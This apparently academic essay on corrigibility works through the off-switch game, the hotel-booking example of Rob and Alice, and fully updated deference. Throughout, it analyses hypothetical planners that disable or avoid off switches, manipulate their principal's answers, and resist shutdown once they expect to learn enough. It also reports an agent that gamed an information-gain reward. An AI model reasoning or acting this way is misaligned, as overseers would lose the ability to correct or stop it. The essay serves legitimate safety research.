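# Deference to a principal's preferences and the incentive to disable or manipulate overseers

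## What it means to tell a planner to defer

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down without resisting, evading or manipulating them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion, but the worry behind it is older. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how hard that would be. An engineer who finds a bug in ordinary software can easily stop the program and edit it. This becomes difficult when a system is capable enough to take the engineer and the switch into account in deciding what to do.

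One proposal is to give a planner no goal except to do what a particular person wants. If she wants it off, being off serves its goal, so it seems to follow that the planner will stop when she asks. Researchers have argued for more than ten years about whether this does follow.

### Planners and their targets

A planner is a system that takes a target, searches over possible actions and picks those it expects to score best on the target. Route-finding software is a small example. The driver types in a destination, and the same search works for any address; nothing in it favours one address over another or checks whether the driver ought to go there. A more general planner would accept "a cup of coffee on this desk", or "as much money as possible in this account", or "whatever Alice wants". *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an essay on a discussion site for alignment researchers,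 builds a whole proposal on this property: find the search process inside a trained network and wire it to a better target, for instance the user's intentions. (Commenters under the essay doubt that real networks contain such a search.)

A planner seldom knows what an action will lead to, so it uses expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The values come from the target and the probabilities from the planner's model of the world, which also covers people, including the chance that one of them will try to switch the planner off.

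The principal is the person or group whose preferences the planner is meant to serve. The overseer is whoever can refuse an action, correct the planner or switch it off. One person often fills both roles, but a booking assistant's principal may be a traveller while its overseer is an engineer at the company that runs it.

### Why a fixed target puts the switch in the way

Suppose a planner's goal is to deliver a cup of coffee to a desk, which is worth 100 points if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its model assigns a 10% chance to somebody switching the machine off on the way, so setting out directly has an expected utility of 90. If the planner first cuts the wire to the switch, it loses one point for the delay but is certain to deliver the coffee. That plan has an expected utility of 99, so the planner chooses it.

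The numbers are invented, but the comparison is general. Suppose the finished task is worth V, the chance of interruption is p, and disabling the switch lowers the score by c. Starting the task immediately then scores (1 − p)V, while disabling the switch first scores V − c. Disabling the switch scores higher whenever c is less than pV, so even a slight chance of interruption is enough if the task is worth a lot and the switch is easy to disable.

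This planner has no built-in survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that it doesn't need one to behave this way, because a machine that is off cannot achieve whatever objective it has. They quote their co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The calculation also ignores why someone might press the switch. If the machine were about to roll over the cat, there would be an excellent reason to stop it, but the cat isn't part of its objective, so the planner counts only a one-in-ten chance of no coffee.

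A better understanding of people does not fix this problem. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises some quantity U and then discovers that its programmers meant it to maximise something else. The agent still scores its options by U, and letting the programmers correct the mistake scores badly, so it has a reason to stop them, by deception if that works. Soares and colleagues are also not hopeful about penalties for deception or for blocking the button. A penalty has to define what it forbids, and the agent then has a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers that fall outside the definition.

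The general form of this argument is called instrumental convergence. Staying in operation helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals will probably try to stay in operation, and will therefore probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with self-preservation. Until the goals and their weights are specified, we can't infer what the agent will do. This objection seems right. The coffee arithmetic holds for a planner with a single fixed goal that shutdown would frustrate, and a planner whose goal is to do what Alice wants may not be like that.

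### What a correctable system has to do

Soares and colleagues set out four requirements for a correctable agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers that they have broken. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agents it creates must also be correctable.

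This requires much more than leaving an off switch alone. One of their examples is an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. If the agent halts on command but the cranes keep moving, because making them responsive would have taken a little time, the agent has not met the last requirement even though it halted.

The paper also asks for a design that gives the system no reason to resist its creators, beyond requiring that it behave well. It argues that building a system that has such reasons and merely lacks the means is unwise, since a cleverer system may find means that nobody thought of. Much of the later literature has taken the same approach, which is why so many of the results concern what a planner would gain by resisting.

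To make the problem tractable, they reduce it to a single shutdown button and add the easily overlooked requirement that the agent have no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it. If the agent values shutdown too highly, it might deliberately cause harm to frighten people into pressing a button it cannot reach. The philosopher Elliott Thornley keeps this requirement in a shorter list from 2024. Thorstad drops it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do no wrong by encouraging people to shut it down. All of them also require the agent to otherwise pursue its goals competently, since an object that does nothing would meet the other requirements.

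### Alice, Rob and five things to defer to

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a simple example from a 2019 book by Russell. Rob, Alice's AI assistant, could book her into an expensive hotel but doesn't know how much she would like that. She might be delighted, or she might resent the bill. Rob can book the hotel at once, do nothing, or propose the booking and wait for her answer. If she refuses, Rob does nothing, so her refusal serves as the off switch.

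Rob's job is to do what Alice wants. That could mean at least five different things, or deference targets, and the choice among them determines how much weight Rob gives her refusal.

Rob could aim at Alice's true preferences, meaning how much she would like the hotel, whatever she says about it. Russell chooses this target. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Under this target, a "no" from Alice matters only as evidence, usually very good evidence, that she would not enjoy the hotel.

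The agent's behavior then depends heavily on how the programmers define "preferences". Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who write "the internal satisfaction of all humans" and trust that people can simply express their dissatisfaction if anything alarming happens. Such an agent would readily seek information, such as whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but the researchers expect that it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

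Rob could instead follow Alice's current instructions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes following a person's instructions from following their intentions, and both from serving their preferences or values. The essay *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* says that instruction-following is currently AI developers' de facto primary target. The earlier *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* explains that this approach is attractive because nobody has to specify human values precisely in advance. Alice's refusal now counts as a new instruction. But if Rob scores its plans by whether they complete the old instruction, "book the hotel", that instruction becomes a fixed target, and Rob has the same reason as the coffee-fetcher to avoid hearing "cancel".

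Rob could instead defer to Alice's approval of each action. Rob estimates how highly she would rate every available action if she thought it over, and takes the one with the highest rating. Because the rating is of the action itself rather than some distant result, Rob has no long-term outcome to protect from her. But Rob can do no better than her judgement allows. Rob won't book a hotel that she would wrongly dismiss, and may take an action that she would rate highly only because she misunderstands it.

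The remaining two targets, whatever Alice will say later and what she would have said without interference, sound alike. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an envelope that contains the agent's goal. If the agent is told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that goal was. If it is told to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write a convenient goal and put it in. The third instruction is to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put in its own note, but that gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

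If Rob defers to whatever Alice will say tomorrow, it has a reason to influence her today. If it defers to what she would have said without interference, it has no such reason, but nobody can look that answer up, and what Alice actually says after talking with Rob is only evidence of it. The rough trade-off is that the planner gains by influencing Alice's word when her word settles the matter, but when her word is evidence for something else, the planner may come to think it knows that thing better than she does.

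### Four ways for deference to fail

The plainest failure is disabling the switch. Rob changes the settings on Alice's account so that bookings no longer need her consent.

Rob can also leave the settings alone and book a non-refundable room at three in the morning, while she is asleep and can't use them. Armstrong and colleagues found a version of this in a small simulated world, where an agent learns which career to pursue by asking a parent. When both parents would name the career that pays less, the agent asks neither and pursues the one that pays more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat disabling and avoiding as a single move, which they describe as bypassing human oversight. That is reasonable for a theorem, since the human has no say in either case. They are different problems for someone designing a safeguard, because even a switch that works perfectly doesn't protect against a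 planner that acts while nobody is near the switch.

In a third kind of case, Rob asks, Alice says "no", and he books anyway because he has concluded that she is wrong about what she would enjoy. Her answer reaches Rob and he understands it, but it doesn't determine what he does.

Rob could also shape Alice's answer by mentioning the rooftop pool and leaving out the price, or by raising the subject the morning after she has had a bad night in a cheap hotel. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them, which rules out both ignoring Alice's answer and shaping it in these ways. This definition depends heavily on what counts as inappropriate. Rob cannot describe a hotel without affecting what Alice thinks of it, and even people find it hard to draw the line between informing someone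 and steering them.

Some of these failures are easier to detect from the logs than others. An overseer who reads them afterwards will find the changed settings and the refusal that Rob overrode, but could mistake the booking at three in the morning for diligence. If Rob shaped the answer, the log will contain a question and a "yes", just as it would if everything had gone well. Blocking one route doesn't change the incentive behind it. A planner that gains by getting past Alice's refusal still gains as much as before by persuading her to change her mind, even if it can no longer change the settings.

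Opinions differ on whether telling Rob to do what Alice wants removes that incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple model, the off-switch game, to support the view that uncertainty about preferences is enough, because a planner that doesn't know what its principal wants, and treats her decisions as evidence of it, does better by leaving her in control of the switch. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* argues that such deference ends once the planner has learned all it expects to from her, after which it acts on its own conclusions and ignores her. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develop, in different ways, the view that correctability needs its own safeguard, such as one small verified module or a separate reward that outranks the task, so that it does not depend on the planner being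 right about what she wants.

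## The case that uncertainty about preferences keeps a planner correctable

The coffee-fetching planner keeps people away from its switch because it treats its objective as settled. Stuart Russell thinks most of AI rests on the same mistake. In what he calls the standard model, engineers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that once a system leaves the laboratory, the objective they write is very unlikely to be complete and correct. His alternative is a machine that follows his three principles, and so serves preferences it has to learn from people's behaviour.

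The principles depend on one another. Suppose Rob thinks it equally likely that Alice values the expensive hotel at 60 or at −40, and has no way to learn more. Its best option is to treat the room as worth the average, 10, and book it, as a machine with a fixed objective would. Russell makes the general point that uncertainty no evidence can resolve averages out of the calculation. Uncertainty changes what the machine does only if the machine can still receive evidence about preferences while it is running, and an obvious source of that evidence is the person who might object to its plan.

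The formal version of this idea is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one payoff but only the human knows the preferences that determine it. The machine starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over what she might want, and revises it as it watches her. She knows it is watching, so she may choose some actions to teach it. Russell compares this with the problem of an employer designing incentives for an employee, who has interests of his own. The machine in an assistance game has no such interests and lacks only information.

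### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added an off switch to a simple assistance game. In the hotel version, Rob moves first and has three options, listed in the table below. The booking is worth U to Alice, and doing nothing is worth 0. Alice knows U and Rob does not, but both score the outcome by it.

| Rob's move | Alice would allow it | Alice would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the booking and wait | U | 0 |
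| Book immediately | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Booking immediately stands for every way of bypassing Alice, so her opinion makes no difference to that row. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows a booking worth U to her. Rob's incentive to defer is then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over Rob's beliefs about U. Rob expects E[π(U) · U] from waiting, E[U] from booking unasked, and 0 from switching itself off. A positive Δ means that waiting beats both alternatives.

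Now suppose that Alice is rational, which here means that she allows the booking when U is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. Take any value u that she might place on the room. Booking immediately yields u, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields whichever of these is larger, because Alice picks the larger one. Since waiting does at least as well as both alternatives for every possible u, it does at least as well on average, and Δ can't be negative. If Rob also gives some probability to U being above 0 and some to its being below, then waiting is strictly better than booking in the bad cases and strictly better than switching off in the good ones, so Δ is positive. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. It also gives the size of the incentive:

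Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }.

The expression E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0) is the benefit Rob would expect to lose by switching itself off, and the other expression in the brackets is the harm it would expect to do by booking without asking. Δ is the smaller of the two because Rob compares waiting with its best alternative.

A correctable agent should have no incentive to resist shutdown or to press its own off button. The theorem covers both cases, and Rob has no incentive to press the button because waiting for a rational Alice is never worse than switching off.

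Neth works through the hotel example with numbers. Suppose Rob thinks U is equally likely to take any value between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth the average, 10. If Rob proposes the booking instead, there is a 60% chance that Alice allows it, in which case the room is worth 30 to her on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which yields 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. Δ also equals the expected harm avoided, 0.4 × 20 = 8, because the bookings Alice refuses would have been worth −20 to her on average.

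If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the room. Booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by half a point.

### Why an answer is worth waiting for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who learns the answer to a question before acting can pick the best action for each answer, instead of the one action that looks best on her present beliefs. She could always ignore the answer and act as she would have anyway, so free information never lowers her expected utility, and raises it whenever some answer would change her choice. Alice's "no" would change Rob's choice from booking to not booking, and that change is worth the 8 points.

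Designers of language-model assistants use the same subtraction. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the value of a clarifying question as the expected utility of deciding after the answer minus the utility of acting now. The assistant asks only if this difference exceeds the burden of asking.

Asking Alice a question gives Rob information but leaves the decision with Rob, while the off switch gives the decision to Alice. If Alice is rational, this difference doesn't matter, because a planner that treated her refusal purely as advice would still follow it. Neth points out that learning from Alice and deferring to her can lead to different decisions once her answer might mislead.

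The comparison also explains why the incentive fades, since an answer that almost certainly won't change Rob's choice is worth almost nothing. Suppose Rob's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 1. For any positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a rational Alice, the formula becomes Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ), where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x.

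| Standard deviation of Rob's belief | Chance that the booking is bad for Alice | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the incentive by a factor of about 20, and halving it again cuts it by a factor of more than 2,000, because a harmful booking becomes less likely and the likely harm gets smaller. Δ never reaches zero here, because a bell curve always has some area below zero. But Theorem 1 assumes that asking has no downside. If interrupting Alice takes a hundredth of a point off the payoff, Rob should ask when the standard deviation is 1 and go ahead without her when it is 0.5.

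This is a serious weakness in practice, since asking people always takes some time or effort. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a penalty for communication to the model and conclude that users who value the off switch should not penalise the machine for sending them messages.

### Certain planners and random switches

If Rob is certain that the room is worth 10 to Alice, but thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that she will refuse it by mistake, waiting is worth 9.5 and booking is worth 10, so Rob books. In general, if Rob is certain that an action is worth a positive amount U, waiting is worse than acting by U times the probability that Alice refuses. If Rob is certain that the action is harmful, waiting is worse than not acting by the size of the harm times the probability that Alice allows it. Waiting is as good as the alternative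 only if she never makes a mistake. This is the corollary to Theorem 1, that a planner certain of the utility defers only to a perfectly rational human. Even then Δ is 0, so the planner has no reason to disable the switch or to protect it.

For Rob to have a reason to wait, he must be uncertain about Alice's preferences and also believe that her decision depends on them. Suppose that in the original example, with values from −40 to 60, Rob believes a random device will block the booking 40% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the 10 from booking right away. Alice also blocks the booking 40% of the time, but waiting for her is worth 18 because she blocks it when it would be bad, while the device blocks it regardless of its value.

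Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this generally. If the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, regardless of its value, waiting is worth p times E[U]. That number lies between 0 and E[U], so waiting can at most match the better of switching off and acting. The coffee-fetching planner treated interruption as having a fixed probability of this kind.

Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the game so that the machine has to learn the utility from data. In their example, a person who wants to make a good risotto compares recipes with different amounts of butter, and the machine infers her taste from the comparisons. They ran 1,000 simulations, in each of which a simulated person made 30 somewhat noisy comparisons. Machines that considered a range of possible utilities made broadly similar decisions and sometimes deferred, while a machine that used only its single best estimate never deferred.

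Benavoli and colleagues conclude that engineers should avoid building AI systems on models that don't represent their own uncertainty. The simulation is weaker support for this than it may seem, because a machine with a single estimate behaves as though it were certain, and the corollary already implies that such a machine won't defer to a person who makes mistakes. The experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't test how large neural networks treat an off switch. It does show that a machine with far too little data to justify certainty can still act as if it were certain, purely because of how it stores what it has learned.

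The later *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats shutdown as part of the assistance game. The person sends an instruction about shutdown along with her preferences, and the machine has explicit moves for blocking its shutdown and for causing it. The model also requires that her ranking of the outcomes and whether she wants the machine off do not depend on each other.

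### What doubt costs the designer

If uncertainty makes a planner defer, a cautious designer might want to make the planner as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who programs Rob for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how preferences vary across customers, and Rob will receive a noisy estimate of the customer's utility from the customer. The designer can make Rob more uncertain than the evidence warrants by programming it to believe that these estimates are noisier than they are.

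This does raise Δ. But Rob produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct inference from the evidence, and beyond that point value falls as deference grows. The loss is steeper when Rob has more actions to choose from.

Alice's power to veto bad proposals doesn't ensure that Rob will make a good one. In an invented example, suppose she would like only one hotel on a list, and Rob's evidence about her preferences lets it pick that hotel 80% of the time. If Rob ignores the evidence and proposes a hotel at random, it picks the right one half the time from a list of two and one time in ten from a list of ten. Alice still has perfect control because she can refuse every wrong proposal, but with ten hotels Rob is nearly useless to her.

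Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. This advice seems right, but it limits the argument. The designer can't set Δ at whatever level she considers safe, since a useful planner's incentive to defer depends on how much it actually has left to learn about Alice.

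### Agents built on assistance games

Assistance games also long faced the practical objection that planning under uncertainty about another person's goals seemed too hard to compute outside toy examples. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) have largely answered this objection in *AssistanceZero*. In their game, based on the block-building video game Minecraft, an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier work had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct block that either player places or removes earns a shared point, and each wrong one loses a point.

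A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts what the finished house looks like and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated human, this assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. In another comparison, an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero.

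Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also noticed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others that were wrong in the same way. Russell's third principle predicts this sort of behaviour, because the assistant treats the correction as evidence about the person's plan.

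The game contains no off switch, however, so Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the assistant was helpful and used corrections, but not whether it would pass up a chance to avoid them. While trying to get the standard method to work, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself, a motive that the shared payoff removes.

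*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a smaller building puzzle to show how an uncertain, well-meaning machine can still be impossible to correct. A human and a robot each have one block left to place, and the human goes first. One shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants both at the side, but the robot starts out 75% confident that the human wants the other shape.

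She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she builds as she would if she were alone, so someone who wants both blocks at the side would certainly make this move, and someone who wants the mixed shape would make it half the time. Its confidence in her actual goal rises from 25% to 40%. That is still less than half, so it puts the last block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side. Both of her possible moves therefore lead to the wrong shape.

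Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that she chooses her move knowing that the robot will interpret it. Placing a block at the side then signals that she wants the side-only shape, and the robot identifies her goal correctly from any starting belief that doesn't rule it out. Their guarantee holds for a perfectly rational human, in games where every goal has a distinct signal that she can send without any loss to herself. An explicit refusal has an advantage here because Rob can't mistake Alice's "no" for an ordinary step towards some other goal.

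Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, building an assistant that needs no extra training. A language model proposes several readings of an ambiguous request and weighs them against the conversation. It then simulates the answers the user might give to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household-planning benchmark with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, so more reasoning didn't by itself make them defer more.

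When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often acted first and let them object. This makes sense for booking a refundable room. The same reasoning favours asking first when an action is irreversible, provided the assistant recognises that it is.

It matters that these agents value the answers they get rather than the act of asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for the information its questions brought in. In early experiments it learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had anything to add, because the cooperative simulated user revealed another part of the request each time. Training it required a stricter simulated user. An agent like this consults people constantly, but it asks to collect reward, and its questions give no reason to think it would accept a refusal.

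*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds. This body of work makes it much more plausible that engineers can build useful agents on Russell's principles, but the claim that such agents would leave an off switch alone still depends on the theorem.

### What the theorem assumes

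Theorem 1 is correct, and its proof is a few lines long. Whether it applies to a real system depends on the following conditions, some stated in the paper and others built into the game.

- The planner already has Alice's utility as its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting an AI to optimise a human's utility a difficult open problem. A planner that is unsure about some unrelated goal learns nothing useful from her refusal.
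- The planner's doubt is real and well calibrated. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as a condition because an overconfident planner has less reason to defer, and a planner with the wrong model of Alice may be confident and mistaken.
- Alice knows what the action is worth to her and refuses it exactly when it would be bad. The planner believes this about her and hears her answer correctly.
- Asking is free, and it changes neither the available options nor what Alice wants. Neth mentions that Rob's proposal might itself alter her preferences.
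- The planner chooses by expected utility. Neth adds that Good's theorem requires it to be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, and argues that planners which are especially averse to bad outcomes, or unsure of their own future reasoning, may turn down free information. Theorem 1 itself seems to need less than this. When Alice is perfectly rational and her decision is final, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives in every possible case, and Rob has nothing to work out afterwards.
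- The game has one round, and Alice's decision is the only new evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a planner with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

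## The case that deference ends once the planner has learned enough

In the off-switch game, Rob can find out what Alice wants only by proposing something and seeing whether she refuses. A capable planner would have many other ways to find out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility* and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the planner would use them, and that once it had learned everything it expected to learn, it would have no reason to defer. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference, where "updating" means revising beliefs in light of evidence.

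### Three theories of what people want

Yudkowsky's example is a planner that is unsure which of three utility functions is the true one. In Scott Alexander's version, from the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and the planner doesn't know which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filling the world with the right product scores 100 and filling it with a wrong one scores 0.

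The planner leans towards blue paperclips and starts making them. Its programmers shout and run for the off switch, which the planner treats as strong evidence against blue. That leaves red paperclips and yellow staples equally likely. Making either one has an expected utility of 50, and making half of each gives 50 for certain. If the planner lets the programmers switch it off, they will pursue what they want, which they know, though less efficiently than the planner would. The planner lets them reach the switch because shutdown has a utility of perhaps 70 whichever theory is true.

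The conditions for this are quite weak. With a thousand equally likely theories, the planner's best guess would score 0.1 on average, and people would only have to do better than that. The theories must conflict, or the planner could pick an outcome that scores well under all of them. The planner also has to believe that human behaviour tracks the truth, so that people choose staples in the worlds where staples are right.

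Yudkowsky grants all this for the sake of argument and then adds an option. The planner could avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which theory is true, and then optimise for that one. If the study lowers the score by 5 points, this option scores 95.

| Option | If people want red paperclips | If people want yellow staples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make red paperclips now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
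| Make yellow staples now | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Stay on, find out, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The number of theories no longer affects the comparison, except that a longer list may take longer to check. Doubt made shutdown attractive by making the planner's own guess look poor. A planner that can resolve the doubt doesn't have to guess, and it would now prefer to leave things to people only if they scored more than 95 by its standard.

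The 70 may be too low, because people who switch off a planner usually repair and restart it or build a better one, and the planner should count what the resulting system would achieve. This correction helps if the repair only makes the system more competent, but not if it changes the system's goals, because the planner scores the repaired system's work by the planner's current standard. If people really want a world with few paperclips or staples, a properly repaired system will score badly under all three theories.

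Alexander illustrates this with a planner whose theories differ only about the colour of the paperclips. People argue that it should let them switch it off because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. The planner asks them the colour, learns that it is red, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

### Why it might resist before it has finished learning

The planner in the table decides to stay on while it is still unsure about red and yellow, because it only needs to foresee that it will find out. If it were switched off today, it would lose the chance to act on what it would have known next month, and under both remaining theories it values that chance more than what people would do in its absence. In an exchange with Stuart Russell printed by Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky says that the planner can foresee reaching the point where it has learned enough, and that it will defend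 itself now.

More generally, a planner that reasons well about evidence can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because if it could, it would already have moved them. So if it can predict that it would want to run things without interference once it had all the evidence, it already has a reason to protect its ability to do so.

In the meantime, it could look very deferential. It doesn't know which product people want, so it has good reason to ask, to make a few samples first, and to drop whatever they reject. It resists only a correction that would stop it from learning and acting later. An overseer who tested it by turning down individual proposals would see it accept every refusal.

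The off-switch game can't represent this because it has a single round. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also leave time out of their model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They mention as an open problem Thornley's observation that an agent that cares about the future may accept a loss now so that it can manipulate the shutdown button later.

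### Doubt that no evidence can settle

Giving the planner a doubt that it can never resolve would not preserve deference, even if learning is what ends it. The planner would average over the possible goals, as Rob did with no way to learn more about Alice, and maximise the average as though it were a fixed goal.

The post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* therefore proposes that people who hope uncertainty will make agents cautious should think about expected information gain instead. This is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change over some number of steps, formally the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of its later beliefs from its present ones. An agent can be extremely unsure about its goal and still expect to gain no information, in which case it has no reason to wait for anybody. The post adds that expected information gain goes to zero fairly quickly for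 an agent following its own chosen course.

Yudkowsky argues that a designer cannot build a planner that trusts people to act on the true theory but is unable to learn that theory by watching them. Shutdown was attractive because people would pursue red paperclips if red was right and staples if staples were right. A planner that watches them choose will therefore learn which is right. If people instead picked one of the two products at random, regardless of which was right, shutdown would score 70 half the time and 0 the other half. That averages 35, and the planner would do better by making something itself.

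People might also act in a way that is tolerable under every remaining theory. The planner would then learn nothing about which theory is true, but would still have a reason to let people decide. Yudkowsky answers that a more capable planner could probably find an action that scores even better under all of those theories.

Another idea is to make the planner expect mistakes to be terrible. A reader of Arbital asked whether a planner would be restricted to baby steps if it thought that the true utility function probably favoured a small target and gave minus a billion for everything else. It probably would, as long as it was unsure where the target was. But finding the target would also be enormously valuable, and the planner can't find it if it is switched off, so it would still have the same reason to stay on.

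### Rob reads the records

The same thing can happen in the hotel example, which involves no world takeover. Rob still believes the room's value is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60, but suppose it can learn the exact figure from Alice's old bookings and reviews. Rob reads them and books only if the figure is above zero. There is a 60% chance of that, and the room is then worth 30 on average, so the plan has an expected value of 18 without Rob asking Alice anything.

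Asking Alice was also worth 18, so the two plans tie. If asking takes up her time, and we subtract 1 point for that, asking is worth 17 and Rob bypasses her.

The records needn't be that good, either. Suppose they show only whether the room is worth more or less than 10 to her. Rob books if the value is in the upper half of the range, where it averages 35, and otherwise does nothing. This is worth 17.5 on average, which is still more than 17. One time in ten, Alice misses a room that she would have mildly enjoyed, but Rob accepts that loss because it is smaller than the loss from asking.

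In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove a general version of the point about cost. If communication has any cost, a planner with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, and an uncertain planner defers to such a person only if the expected gain covers the cost. That gain shrinks as the planner gets evidence from other sources, until it no longer covers the cost.

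The incentive to defer can shrink quickly as Rob learns. In the bell-curve version of Rob's beliefs, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If Rob gets two hints about the room, each as noisy as its initial belief, and the mean stays at 1, the incentive to defer falls from 0.083 to just under 0.01. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.01 points, Rob asks before the hints but not after them. However, this example covers only one question about one room. Alice will want other things later, and a planner that keeps meeting new situations will keep having things to ask.

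Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't refute their theorem. With a rational Alice and free communication, the best Rob can get from the records is a tie. Something has to break the tie, such as the cost of asking, or a belief that Alice's refusal would be wrong by the standard Rob is using. The paperclip planner has such a belief, since it expects people to switch it off when staying on scores 95 and shutdown scores 70.

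Russell makes much the same point in the 2022 exchange. He says that staying on to observe is an action, so the off-switch game applies to it. If the planner isn't sure that people will allow it, perhaps because the planner is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, it should let them decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he doesn't see the problem. But whether it is harmless depends on what the planner does afterwards. A planner would defer if it asked permission for the whole plan, including the last step, and trusted the answer, but Yudkowsky's planner doesn't trust the answer because it expects to know better.

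Another reason to keep listening to Alice is that she may know facts the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows her utility function exactly may lack such a fact, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. Rob may know precisely how much she hates noise but not know that builders are about to start work next door. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark therefore counts a planner's goal as settled only if the planner also expects no help from its overseers in carrying the goal out. Fully updated deference needs this stronger sense of "learned enough", because a planner that had finished learning about people's wishes could still defer to them on other facts until it found a quicker way to learn those facts.

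### Does a planner with the right values need correcting?

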